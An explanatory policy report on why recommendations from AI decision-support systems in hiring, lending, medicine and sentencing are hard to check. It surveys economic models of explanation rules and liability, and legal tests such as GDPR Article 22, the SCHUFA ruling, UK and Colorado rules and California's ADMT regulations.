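# Regulating AI Decision Support That Cannot Be Monitored: Accountability and Compliance Costs

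## Why some AI recommendations cannot be checked

A decision-support system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation informs a decision that a person formally makes. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, hospitals use them to catch sepsis early, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The developer is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation, such as an employer or a bank, that uses it to make decisions about people. These systems are hard to regulate because, once a decision has been made, outsiders often cannot tell what the software advised, why it did so, or how much the advice affected the decision.

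Suppose a recruiter opens an application, sees a match score of 2 out of 5, looks through the résumé and rejects the applicant. Later the applicant, or a regulator acting on her complaint, wants to know whether the software caused the rejection. An outsider would need to know what score the recruiter saw, how the software produced it, whether the recruiter would have rejected her anyway, and whether the score was fair. Any of these facts may be unavailable. Such cases are probably becoming more common, since 93% of talent acquisition professionals in a LinkedIn survey reported by HR Dive said they were increasing their use of AI in 2026.

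### Advice, decisions and accountability

Decision support software gives its output to a person who makes the decision, so a reviewer has to ask how far the output influenced that decision. The question doesn't arise when software rejects an applicant by itself, because the output is the decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require some kind of human oversight or involvement. The person may be there to catch errors, protect the dignity of the people concerned, slow the process down, or take responsibility for the result. These are different jobs, so a recruiter can take responsibility for a rejection without ever having tested the score behind it.

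Involving a human reviewer can also place a decision outside some legal protections. European data protection law gives people certain rights against "solely" automated decisions. In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König note the worry that a marginal human intervention is enough to keep a decision out of that category.

Krafft and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that somebody can demand information and reasons, and that somebody can impose consequences if the reasons are bad or missing. They add that transparency is hardly any use without the power to impose consequences. The recruiter's case suggests that somebody must also be able to test the reasons. If the employer answers that its recruiter used her own judgment, and no evidence could contradict that, the applicant is no better off for having received a reason.

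### Nobody kept the output

The most obvious reason a recommendation cannot be checked is that no record of it exists. A recruiter might paste a résumé into a chatbot, read the answer and close the window without saving it. A ranking tool might recalculate its list each time someone new applies and overwrite the old order. The applicant, the auditor and the regulator then cannot check the recommendation, and neither can an employer that wants to defend itself. Running the software again may not reproduce the recommendation, because the developer may have changed the model and some systems give different answers to the same input.

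A rule can remove this obstacle for future decisions, though not for past ones, by requiring a log of what the system received, what it advised and what the person then did. Whether the log is complete enough depends largely on the rule's wording. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years. It gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples but does not mention scores. Although a regulator could read the general phrase as covering scores, a deployer that kept only the listed items could show which model ran but not what the recruiter saw.

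### The output or the method is secret

Sometimes the record exists, but its owner will not disclose it. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, calls this proprietary opacity in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020). He distinguishes it from complex opacity, where understanding a system takes specialist skill, and natural opacity, where humans cannot explain the system's method at all.

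His main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that rates defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to commit further crimes. A Wisconsin judge cited its assessment when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis could see his scores, but neither he nor his lawyer could question how the program had reached them, because the developer, Equivant, treats its method as a trade secret. Job applicants may know even less. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the hiring-software company Eightfold AI scored unsuspecting applicants from 0 to 5 for potential employers. They say applicants had no opportunity to correct inaccuracies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). A court has yet to test these allegations.

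Secrecy prevents the affected person and the outside auditor from checking a recommendation. It often prevents the deployer too, because the deployer buys a score without seeing the model. The developer knows how the model works, so a rule can remove this obstacle. Chesterman points out that a court can order disclosure. The usual objection is that disclosure helps competitors and people who want to cheat the system. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that even disclosing a score could let people reverse-engineer the model. Confidential inspection by a regulator meets most of that objection, but the affected person then has to trust the regulator.

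AI recommendations that are state secrets are harder to check. Crootof and colleagues note that militaries increasingly use AI assistants to assess threats and recommend targets. If a government classifies such a recommendation, a rule can give access to an inspector with security clearance, but the people the decision affects still won't be able to see the recommendation.

Even an auditor with access to a system may not see how it behaves in normal use. An audit is a structured test of a system or its records by someone outside the team that runs it, and that team may prepare for the test. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote code to make its cars' emissions look lower in regulators' tests than in normal use. An auditor of hiring software therefore needs a way to confirm that the model being tested is the one recruiters use.

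### The system is too complex to understand

Even someone with full access to the system may be unable to explain the score. Chesterman calls this complex opacity when several teams have added to a system over the years and no layperson can follow it, but a specialist with enough time could. The applicant cannot understand such a system, and usually the recruiter cannot either. Courts and regulators hire experts to explain it, as they do in disputes over engineering or medicine.

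Natural opacity comes from the way some systems learn, and it affects their developers as much as everyone else. Krafft and colleagues describe one algorithm that derives rules from past cases and another, usually quite simple, that applies those rules to a new case. No programmer wrote the derived rules, and in a neural network they are numbers that do not correspond to reasons a person would give. Chesterman gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain.

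When a system's inner workings cannot be inspected, a rule can only require indirect checks. It can require a simplified explanation of an output, such as a short list of the factors that lowered a job applicant's score, but the list may omit part of what drove the result. A rule can also require outside tests, in which an auditor changes one detail of a résumé, such as the name of a college, runs it again and sees whether the score changes. Krafft and colleagues call this black-box analysis. It can reveal a pattern of unfair treatment without revealing how the model works, but the results apply only to the version tested.

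If a machine's decision cannot be explained, Chesterman writes, society must either accept it without an explanation or keep machines out of such decisions. He thinks the right choice varies by field. Doctors prescribe drugs that succeed in clinical trials even when nobody is sure how they work, but a judge must give defendants reasons for the decisions in their own cases. Hiring seems to fall between the two. Employers do not give written reasons for every rejection, but discrimination law forbids them to act on certain reasons, and an opaque model can hide those reasons. Amazon shut down a résumé screener after its programmers found that it had learned to mark down women's applications.

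### Reliance is hidden in the recruiter's mind

Suppose now that the log shows a score of 2 and that experts understand the model perfectly. The recruiter says that she read the résumé and made up her own mind. Whether she is right depends on whether she would have rejected this applicant if she had never seen the score. Nobody can check this, because she made the decision only once, with the score in front of her. She may not know herself, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. Krafft and colleagues write that human intentions "ultimately remain a 'black box'".

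No one, not even a regulator with every file, can tell from agreement alone whether a score influenced a decision. Crenshaw objects that inferring influence from agreement confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same result independently. That is logically correct, but agreement does not prove independence either, so when the other evidence runs out, the law needs a rule for which side loses. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general has put that risk on the employer by presuming that a score mattered if the recruiter saw it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin leaned the other way in the Loomis case. According to Chesterman's *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, it upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the score was "not determinative", although the trial judge had cited the COMPAS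 assessment in his reasons.

Rules can produce better evidence of a score's influence, though not certainty. They can require a recruiter to write down a judgment before seeing the score, which the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggested as possible proof of independence. They can also fix the score's weight in advance. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department has since replaced, contained two sample disclosures that show why this helps. In one, an employer gives the automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores, so anyone with the figures can work out whether a higher automated score would have changed the result. In the other, a landlord's employee "reviews" a score used to set a tenant's security deposit, and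 nobody can calculate what the review contributed. An employer could also hide the scores from its recruiters at random and compare rejection rates with and without them. That would measure how much the scores matter on average, but not whether a score changed the result for a particular applicant.

The same uncertainty affects human review, in which a person with authority to change the result examines an AI output or a decision based on it. Colorado's legislators made it a condition that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". To enforce that condition, a regulator again needs to find out what someone was thinking.

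### No correct answer exists

The remaining question was whether 2 out of 5 was a fair mark. Most people who look at an email will agree on whether it is spam, Chesterman observes, so people notice a spam filter's mistakes and its developer can correct them. A prediction of how well someone will perform in a job is harder to check because people disagree about what good performance is. Labels of character are harder still. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Eightfold suit, mentions "team player" and "introvert" as labels that the software attached to applicants before any human looked at them, and it is hard to say what fact would prove either label wrong.

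Rejecting an applicant also prevents the employer from checking whether the recommendation was right. Krafft and colleagues use the term ground truth for the known outcomes from which a system learns, such as whether customers bought the products that a website recommended to them. An employer has ground truth only for the people it hires, because it never sees how the others would have performed. If the software wrongly marks down a whole group of capable applicants, the employer's own data will not reveal the mistake. The employer could deliberately hire some low scorers and see how they do, but that would mean hiring people it expects to be worse.

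Even when the outcome is known, people may disagree about the standard for judging a recommendation. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with later reoffending and, in Chesterman's summary, found the predictions correct in nearly two-thirds of cases. But among people who did not reoffend, African Americans were almost twice as likely as whites to have been labelled "high risk". Critics accused ProPublica of oversimplifying risk assessment and cherry-picking results. Krafft and colleagues note that mathematical definitions of fairness are partly incompatible, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

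This obstacle affects auditors most, because an audit for accuracy needs a correct answer to compare the output with. Users, affected people and regulators lack one too. A rule cannot supply that answer, but it can set a standard or direct attention to the reasons for the output, which are sometimes bad enough to settle the matter. Chesterman cites an audit of a résumé-screening program in which the two strongest signs of good job performance were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse. One could see that something was wrong without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed.

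### What counts as a compliance burden

All of these remedies place a burden on someone. The compliance burden of a rule is the money, staff time and delay that an organisation would have avoided without it. A bank that already stores every credit score for its own protection therefore bears little extra burden from a duty to keep logs. Typical items are storage, notices to applicants, outside audits, legal advice, and the training and pay of reviewers. Crenshaw's list for Colorado includes naming every data broker, school or court that supplied personal data. He also counts harms that would not appear on an invoice, such as the exposure of trade secrets and a greater risk of fraud, and complains that the state published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost.

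Krafft and colleagues assume that society should want effective control at the lowest possible cost. They would reserve full reconstruction of how an output came about for uses that justify the effort. The cost also depends heavily on which obstacle a rule addresses. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants to interview. Storing the 87 scores takes almost no effort. If the recruiter must instead record her own judgment of each applicant before she sees any score, she has to read all 87 applications, and the employer loses most of the time it bought the software to save.

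## Models of overseeing an algorithm the regulator cannot fully see

A regulator who cannot inspect a whole scoring model can ask for a summary of it, or ban lenders and employers from using models too large to inspect. Economists compare these rules using principal-agent models, in which a principal sets limits on an agent whose choices she cannot fully observe. The results hold only under the assumptions economists make, so they cannot show how real lenders behave, but they show which facts the case for a rule depends on.

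### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, make the principal a financial regulator and the agent a lender. The lender has a file *x* on each applicant, with facts such as past defaults and credit limits. It chooses a prediction function *f* that turns the file into a score *f*(*x*), the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The outcome *y* is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The lender only wants accurate scores, so it tries to make this quantity small:

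lender's loss = average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))²

The regulator also wants accurate scores, but she objects when minority applicants get lower scores on average:

regulator's loss = average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))² + λ × (average majority score − average minority score)

The number λ measures how much accuracy the regulator would give up to narrow the gap. If λ is zero, both sides want the same function and she has nothing to regulate.

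If the regulator could read *f*, she would order the lender to use the function that minimises her own loss. Blattner and colleagues assume that she can't, because *f* has too many parameters or because the lender keeps it secret. She sees only a projection of *f*, which is a linear regression of the scores on a few variables she picks. The regression gives each variable a coefficient, which measures how much the score tends to rise when that variable rises. She cannot tell apart the many functions that produce the same coefficients, but she can dictate what the coefficients must be.

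The lender then follows the rules for the listed coefficients and fits the rest of the model for accuracy. Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring manager who scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether their résumé has gaps. The company sees only how the score depends on the degree, so it fully controls that effect but has no control over the effect of gaps. If the women who apply have more gaps than the men, the scores may still put women at a disadvantage.

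### When a ban on complex models is better

The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only a short linear formula on a few variables. She could then see and dictate the whole formula. But the lender would have to ignore any information the other variables contain about who will repay.

Blattner and colleagues compare the two rules by the error each leaves relative to the regulator's ideal scores. Under a ban, the error is the part of her ideal scores that a short formula cannot reproduce. Under an explanation rule, it is the part of the difference between her ideal scores and the lender's that the explanation variables cannot capture. The ban is better for her only if its error is smaller.

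Suppose the best short formula misses the regulator's ideal score by 10 points for a typical applicant. The lender's ideal differs from hers by 6 points, but setting the coefficients reduces that difference to 2. She should then allow the complex model, because 2 is less than 10. If the lender's ideal differed from hers by 15 points, in ways unrelated to the variables she can check, she should ban the complex model. A ban makes sense when a short formula predicts nearly as well, or when the lender's aims are both far from the regulator's and hard to detect. Chesterman described a choice between accepting unexplained decisions and keeping machines out. In this model the regulator can also allow the complex model and set the coefficients, which is often better than either.

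A ban has no benefit when the two sides agree on how to score each person and differ only on which people matter. For example, a vendor might tune a diagnostic tool to its own sample of patients, while the hospital that buys it treats older ones. A flexible model can give each kind of patient the right prediction, which suits both. A short formula has to compromise between kinds of patients, and it creates a conflict because the best compromise for the vendor's sample isn't the best one for the hospital. This result assumes plenty of data on every kind of patient the hospital treats, which a hospital with unusual patients may not have.

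### Why a targeted explanation beats a general one

Most explanation tools try to describe as much of a model's behaviour as possible in a few variables. Blattner and colleagues call such a summary agnostic, because it ignores what the regulator is worried about. They compare it with a targeted explanation, which uses the variables that best predict where the lender's ideal scores differ from the regulator's, and prove that, in their model, the targeted explanation is at least as good for the regulator.

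The regulator can correct the lender's model only on the few variables included in the explanation. A general explanation of a credit score will probably feature missed payments, since these predict default well, but the lender and the regulator may largely agree on how to treat them. If she is worried about a gap between groups, the best variables to include are those that predict which group an applicant belongs to. If the lender records group membership itself and the law allows her to use it, she can simply regulate each group's average score.

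A weakness of targeted explanations is that the regulator has to know in advance what she is looking for. For example, five variables chosen to reveal racial gaps may reveal little about the treatment of disabled applicants.

### The test on credit data

Blattner and colleagues then tested these rules on the real credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to train models that predict default within two years. The complex model used boosted decision trees with 518 variables. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the explanations also had five variables. The data did not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They assumed that the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

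| Rule | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex model, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

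An unconstrained lender approved majority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A general explanation cut the gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one cut it almost to zero. The simple model left a gap of 1.8 points if the lender chose the formula and 1.0 if the regulator did, and it predicted repayment less accurately in both cases. (The paper's introduction describes the simple model as *reducing* the gap by 1.0 points, which does not match its own results.)

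The targeted explanation worked by changing how the model treated variables such as average credit card limit. In the lender's own model, a higher limit was associated with a lower predicted default rate. The regulator's constraint removed that advantage. People whom banks excluded in the past tend to have lower limits, so the variable correlates with group membership as well as risk.

These results favour explanation over a ban, but less clearly than the approval figures suggest. Blattner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small. A lender that gave everyone the same score would have an error of about 0.130, so the unconstrained model explains about 28% of the variation in repayment, and the model under a targeted explanation explains about 21%. The second figure is no better than that of a single commercial credit score, which the researchers tested as a benchmark. A gap in average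 scores of 4.0 points also remained under the targeted explanation, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. That gap would affect borrowers whose interest rate depends on their score.

The test also makes a ban look more harmful to accuracy than it needs to be. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, barely worse than the boosted trees. The simple model did worse mostly because it used only five variables. A rule that banned boosted trees but allowed long linear formulas would therefore reduce the lender's accuracy very little, although a formula with 518 coefficients would also be too long for anyone to take in at a glance.

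In a second test, the regulator worried about defaults in a recession. Either kind of explanation reduced the error in a bad economy from 0.178 to about 0.156. Targeting added almost nothing because the variables that predict default in general also identify the people most at risk in a recession.

Both tests rely heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the regulator has the same data as the lender, so she can calculate the coefficients she wants. Few agencies could do this for every lender they oversee. The second is that the lender cares only about accuracy. A lender that wanted to exclude a group could comply with all five coefficients and discriminate through the other 513 variables, and the explanation would not reveal it.

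### A short explanation must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that no explanation of a sufficiently complex model can be both short and exact, so a regulator cannot escape these compromises with a better explanation. The proof treats an explanation as a second function *g* that imitates the model *f*. It measures the complexity of each function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If *g* is much simpler than *f*, the two give different answers for at least one input.

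Suppose *g* matched *f* on every input. Then the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be no more complex than *g*. That contradicts the assumption that *g* is much simpler.

The theorem does not establish how many answers differ, which ones, or by how much. A lender might follow a one-line rule for all but an arbitrary 5,000 of ten million possible applicant files. A regulator who receives only that rule has an explanation that is wrong for 0.05% of files. Most people would accept that error if the exceptions were scattered at random, but not if all 5,000 files came from one neighbourhood. Where the errors fall matters for oversight, and it is also the reason to target an explanation.

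A law requiring a short, exact summary of every complex model would therefore be impossible to comply with. Rao goes further and argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error together. Whether that is right depends on what counts as negligible. An error on one file in ten million is enough to satisfy the theorem, but no regulator would worry about it if the file were random.

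Laws that entitle rejected applicants to the main reasons for their rejection require much less than a summary of the whole model. Rao himself argues that an explanation of how a model behaves around one case can be far simpler than an explanation of the whole and still be accurate for that case and those near it. The theorem therefore does not justify a lender's refusal to give such reasons, but it does mean that regulators should ask how often, and for whom, an explanation fails. They cannot use Kolmogorov complexity itself as a test, since no general method can calculate it, and a model with millions of parameters may have a short exact equivalent that nobody has found.

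### Agreement does not reveal influence

So far, the score alone has decided each application, at a fixed cut-off. That makes the regulator's job easier, because she can test the model after the lender trains it and before anyone uses it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) considers this stage a special advantage of regulating algorithms. Human discretion usually can't be tested in advance, because nobody can write down how a person will judge future applicants. With a decision-support system, the regulator can test the score beforehand but has to infer from records how the person used it.

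Suppose two loan officers, Ana and Ben, each review 100 applications with a tool that recommends approval or rejection. Each of them matches the tool in 90 cases. Ana reads every file and would have made the same 100 decisions without the tool. Ben, left alone, would have matched it in only 60 cases. In the other 40 he disagreed at first, but he gave way in 30 of them. The same relationship holds for both:

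final agreement = unaided agreement + (share of disagreements in which the officer gives way × remaining cases)

For Ana this is 90 + (0 × 10), and for Ben it is 60 + (0.75 × 40). The lender's log of recommendations and final decisions shows 90 for both, so the log cannot be used to tell them apart, even under a presumption like Colorado's.

Having the two officers record their decisions before they see the recommendation shows directly how they differ. Ana's first decisions match the tool's recommendations 90 times and Ben's match 60 times. The log also identifies the 30 applicants for whom Ben changed his mind. However, an officer who knows that the recommendation is coming may put little effort into the first decision or look at the tool early. Committing to a decision in writing may also make an officer more reluctant to change it, in which case the log understates how much the tool influences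 her in normal use.

The lender could also hide the recommendation in a random half of cases while still storing it. Ana matches the recommendation about 90% of the time whether or not she sees it, while Ben's rate falls from about 90% to 60% when it is hidden. The difference, zero for Ana and 30 points for Ben, measures the tool's average influence. The officers do no extra work, but the lender needs enough cases. With 100 visible and 100 hidden, chance alone could move Ben's result by about 11 points in either direction, and reliably detecting a difference of only 5 points would take about 700 of each. The experiment can also miss the tool's influence on an officer who gives in to it in some cases and contradicts it out of irritation in just as many others, because the two effects average to zero.

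Someone in Ben's position may have good reason to give way. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) works out the incentives of a doctor who uses an opaque diagnostic tool and wants to limit her liability. If she agrees with the tool and it is right, she owes nothing. If she agrees and it is wrong, she may share the liability with the manufacturer. If she overrides it and it was right, she bears the whole liability, *L*. Suppose she and the manufacturer split any shared liability equally, and the tool is right with probability *p*. Agreeing then costs her (1 − *p*) × *L*/2 on average, and overriding costs her *p* × *L*. Agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is more than one third, so following the tool can reduce her expected liability even if it is wrong more often than it is right.

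Wei and colleagues concede that probably nobody would certify a tool that bad. The calculation also leaves out what the doctor knows about her patient. A tool that is right 80% of the time overall may be right much less often when she has noticed something it missed. The calculation also assumes that courts will treat a doctor who overrides a correct tool more harshly than one who follows a wrong one, which experiments with mock jurors could test. Still, it shows that a regulator should expect a cautious professional to agree with the tool often, whatever she privately thinks. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research in which doctors' judgment was most independent when the AI read the images second, which is consistent with the argument for recording a human judgment first.

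### Rejected applicants leave no outcome

Ben may have been right to give way those 30 times. If the tool was right in those cases, deferring to it improved his decisions. To find out, the lender would need to know who later repaid, but the applicants it rejected had no loan to repay. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 800, of which 680 are repaid and 120 are not. Of the 200 people it rejected, anywhere from none to all might have repaid. The lender's share of correct decisions could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 88%, and further study of the same records will not narrow that range. A new model trained on the 800 approved borrowers may repeat any mistakes the old one made about the other 200.

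The credit test by Blattner and colleagues has the same limitation. About 85% of the accepted borrowers in their data repaid, but there is no repayment figure for the 50,000 rejected applicants in the recession test, so they had to assume one. They built an example in which every rejected applicant defaults in a bad economy and repays in a good one, but this is not an estimate of actual repayment. A less obvious limitation is that the main test includes only people who had already obtained a credit card, so the gap among all applicants could be larger or smaller than the 4.5 points measured.

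Missing outcomes also distort the record of human review. If an officer approves a loan that the tool recommended rejecting, the borrower's later payments show which was right. If the officer refuses a loan that the tool recommended approving, there are no payments to check, so nobody finds out. A lender that judged its officers by their overrides would see their mistaken approvals but miss their mistaken rejections, which would give a careful officer one more reason to reject.

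The lender can get the missing information by approving some rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 50 of the 200 and 35 repaid, it could estimate that about 140 of the 200 were good risks. However, it would have to accept 15 defaults and a rule that some people get loans by lottery. Even complete data on outcomes would mix the lender's conduct with luck. As Gillis and colleagues point out, a recession can cause defaults on loans that were sensible when the lender made them. They therefore see value in testing the model before use, although this may cost a regulator more, since she may need the training data and staff who can evaluate the model. Examining a model only after its results look bad is cheaper, but wrongful rejections may never show up in those results.

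### Liability for the doctor who uses the tool

A regulator can also leave the algorithm unregulated and make its user liable for the harm. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule bars health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through the clinical tools they use. When the government proposed the rule, it said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed, but might be liable for decisions they made in reliance on them. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) examines how such liability affects the doctor's use of AI and the developer's design.

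In the model, a developer first chooses how accurate its tool will be for each of two groups of patients. Accuracy is more expensive to achieve for the disadvantaged group, for instance because there is less data about them. A doctor then chooses between two treatments, only one of which is right for the patient. She starts with her own estimate of which is right and decides whether to consult the tool. If following the tool leads her to choose the wrong treatment for a disadvantaged patient, she pays a liability cost, but only if the tool is less accurate for that group than for the other.

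In a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, the tool is right for 90% of advantaged patients and 80% of disadvantaged ones, and using it has no cost. A doctor who is 75% sure of the right treatment for a disadvantaged patient gains 5 points of accuracy by following the tool, while one who is 85% sure does better alone. The doctor therefore consults it whenever she is less than 80% sure. Luan and colleagues assume that her initial estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so she consults it for 60% of disadvantaged patients. Suppose the regulator then adds a liability cost worth half the benefit of a correct treatment. Because the tool is wrong 20% of the time, this reduces the value of following it by the equivalent of 10 points, and she consults it only when she is less than 70% sure. Her use of the tool falls to 40% of cases for disadvantaged patients, whom the rule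 is meant to protect, and stays at 80% for advantaged patients.

Higher liability can reverse this effect, because a developer whose customers avoid its product has a reason to improve it. If the developer raised accuracy for disadvantaged patients to 90%, the gap and the liability would disappear, and in the example the doctor would consult the tool for 80% of patients in each group. In the full model, use for disadvantaged patients therefore falls at first as liability rises, then recovers once the developer shifts investment towards them or switches to a design with equal accuracy. A moderate penalty can be worse for these patients than a small or large one.

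Luan and colleagues also find that requiring tools to be equally accurate for advantaged and disadvantaged patients can harm both groups. Because accuracy for disadvantaged patients is expensive, a developer might comply by settling for, say, 82% accuracy for everyone. Advantaged patients would lose a lot and disadvantaged patients would gain little. If insurers pay doctors for each use of AI, doctors may also consult the tool when they would do better without it.

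Liability has opposite effects in the two medical models because different acts trigger it. In Wei and colleagues' model, the doctor agrees with the tool because she fears a malpractice claim if she overrides it when it is correct, whereas in Luan and colleagues' model, she avoids the tool because she fears a discrimination claim if she follows it when it is wrong. Real doctors face both risks, but neither model combines them.

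Luan and colleagues also assume that the doctor knows how accurate the tool is for each group, but many doctors do not. They treat any accuracy gap as a source of liability, although it is unsettled how far the federal rule covers tools that do not use race or another protected trait as an input. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but an executive order directs federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects, which lowers the liability a doctor can expect. In the model, lower liability can weaken the developer's incentive to improve the tool for disadvantaged patients. Doctors may use the tool more or less, depending on how high the liability was initially.

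## Legal tests of whether a person or the AI made the decision

Many laws on automated decisions apply only if software played a large enough part in the decision. In the European Union, a bank that lets a program refuse a loan usually has to offer the applicant a review by a human, but it may not have to if an employee refuses the loan after looking at the program's score. New York City's law on hiring tools covers only those that substantially assist or replace the employer's own judgment. Before a regulator can enforce any duty under these laws, she has to establish how much the software contributed to the decision.

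She cannot observe that directly, and as the loan officers Ana and Ben showed, she cannot infer it from how often an officer agrees with the tool. Lawmakers have therefore based their tests on facts that are easier to prove. Europe's test is whether a person took a real part in the decision. California's is what the reviewer knew, examined and was allowed to change, and Colorado's is largely whether the reviewer saw the output. An employer can change any of these facts without changing how much the software influences its decisions.

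### "Solely automated" decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

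Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exempt every decision that a person handles, in guidelines they adopted in 2018. They wrote that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that an employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A regulator can check authority and access to data fairly easily, but still has to find out whether the employee influenced the result.

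In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard an appeal against Uber by drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases before it acted, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The judges could rule without finding out what the employees were thinking because they held the lack of evidence against Uber, the only party in a position to keep any.

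In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some decisions that a person does make. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the lender would owe her one but lack the information, which SCHUFA would have no duty to disclose.

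The ruling makes it harder for a lender to claim that a loan officer made the decision, but the "draws strongly" test still depends on how much the lender relies on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice worked from that finding without setting a percentage that would meet the test. A lender whose officers refuse 75% of low scorers could argue that they do not draw strongly on the score. Officers who study every file might still refuse 97% of low scorers because those applicants really are bad risks. The ruling also concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is less clear how it applies to an employer that scores applicants with its own software.

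### Meaningful involvement and reasonable inquiry in the United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been in force since February 2026. Under these articles, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This statutory test is roughly the one European authorities had already set out in guidelines.

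The Act also reduced the consequences of failing the test. For most kinds of data, a British company may now automate a significant decision without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The new articles do not settle what counts as "meaningful" involvement. Article 22D lets a minister classify particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not by regulation, so a future government could exempt many decisions, or bring them in, without a new Act.

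Public bodies in Britain have an older duty with no such threshold. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), an education minister had ordered a council to continue with a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected majority wanted to drop. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock wrote that a court should consider whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

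The Tameside duty lets a court review a decision made with AI advice without determining how far the advice swayed the official. Suppose a benefits officer stops a payment after a program rates the claimant as high risk, without ever having found out what the rating measures. A court could hold that she failed to inform herself, whether or not the rating changed her decision. The same reasoning would apply to an official who relies on an AI summary that omits an important fact.

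The duty has limited force in practice. Judges generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Even when they find an error, they must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without it, so they have to consider influence again at that stage. The duty also does not bind private employers or banks.

### What the reviewer can do in California

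The California privacy agency's regulations cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they understand the output well enough to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and are free to decide differently as a result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this test for coverage a relatively high bar for a system to reach. Businesses' duties under the regulations begin on 1 January 2027.

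An investigator can check these conditions from training records, job descriptions and the files the reviewer opened, without guessing what the reviewer would have decided without the tool. But the conditions don't limit how much the tool's output may influence the reviewer. Ben, the loan officer, deferred to the tool in 30 of the 40 cases where he at first disagreed with it. The tool would still fall outside the California rules if he understood its output, read the files and was free to overrule it.

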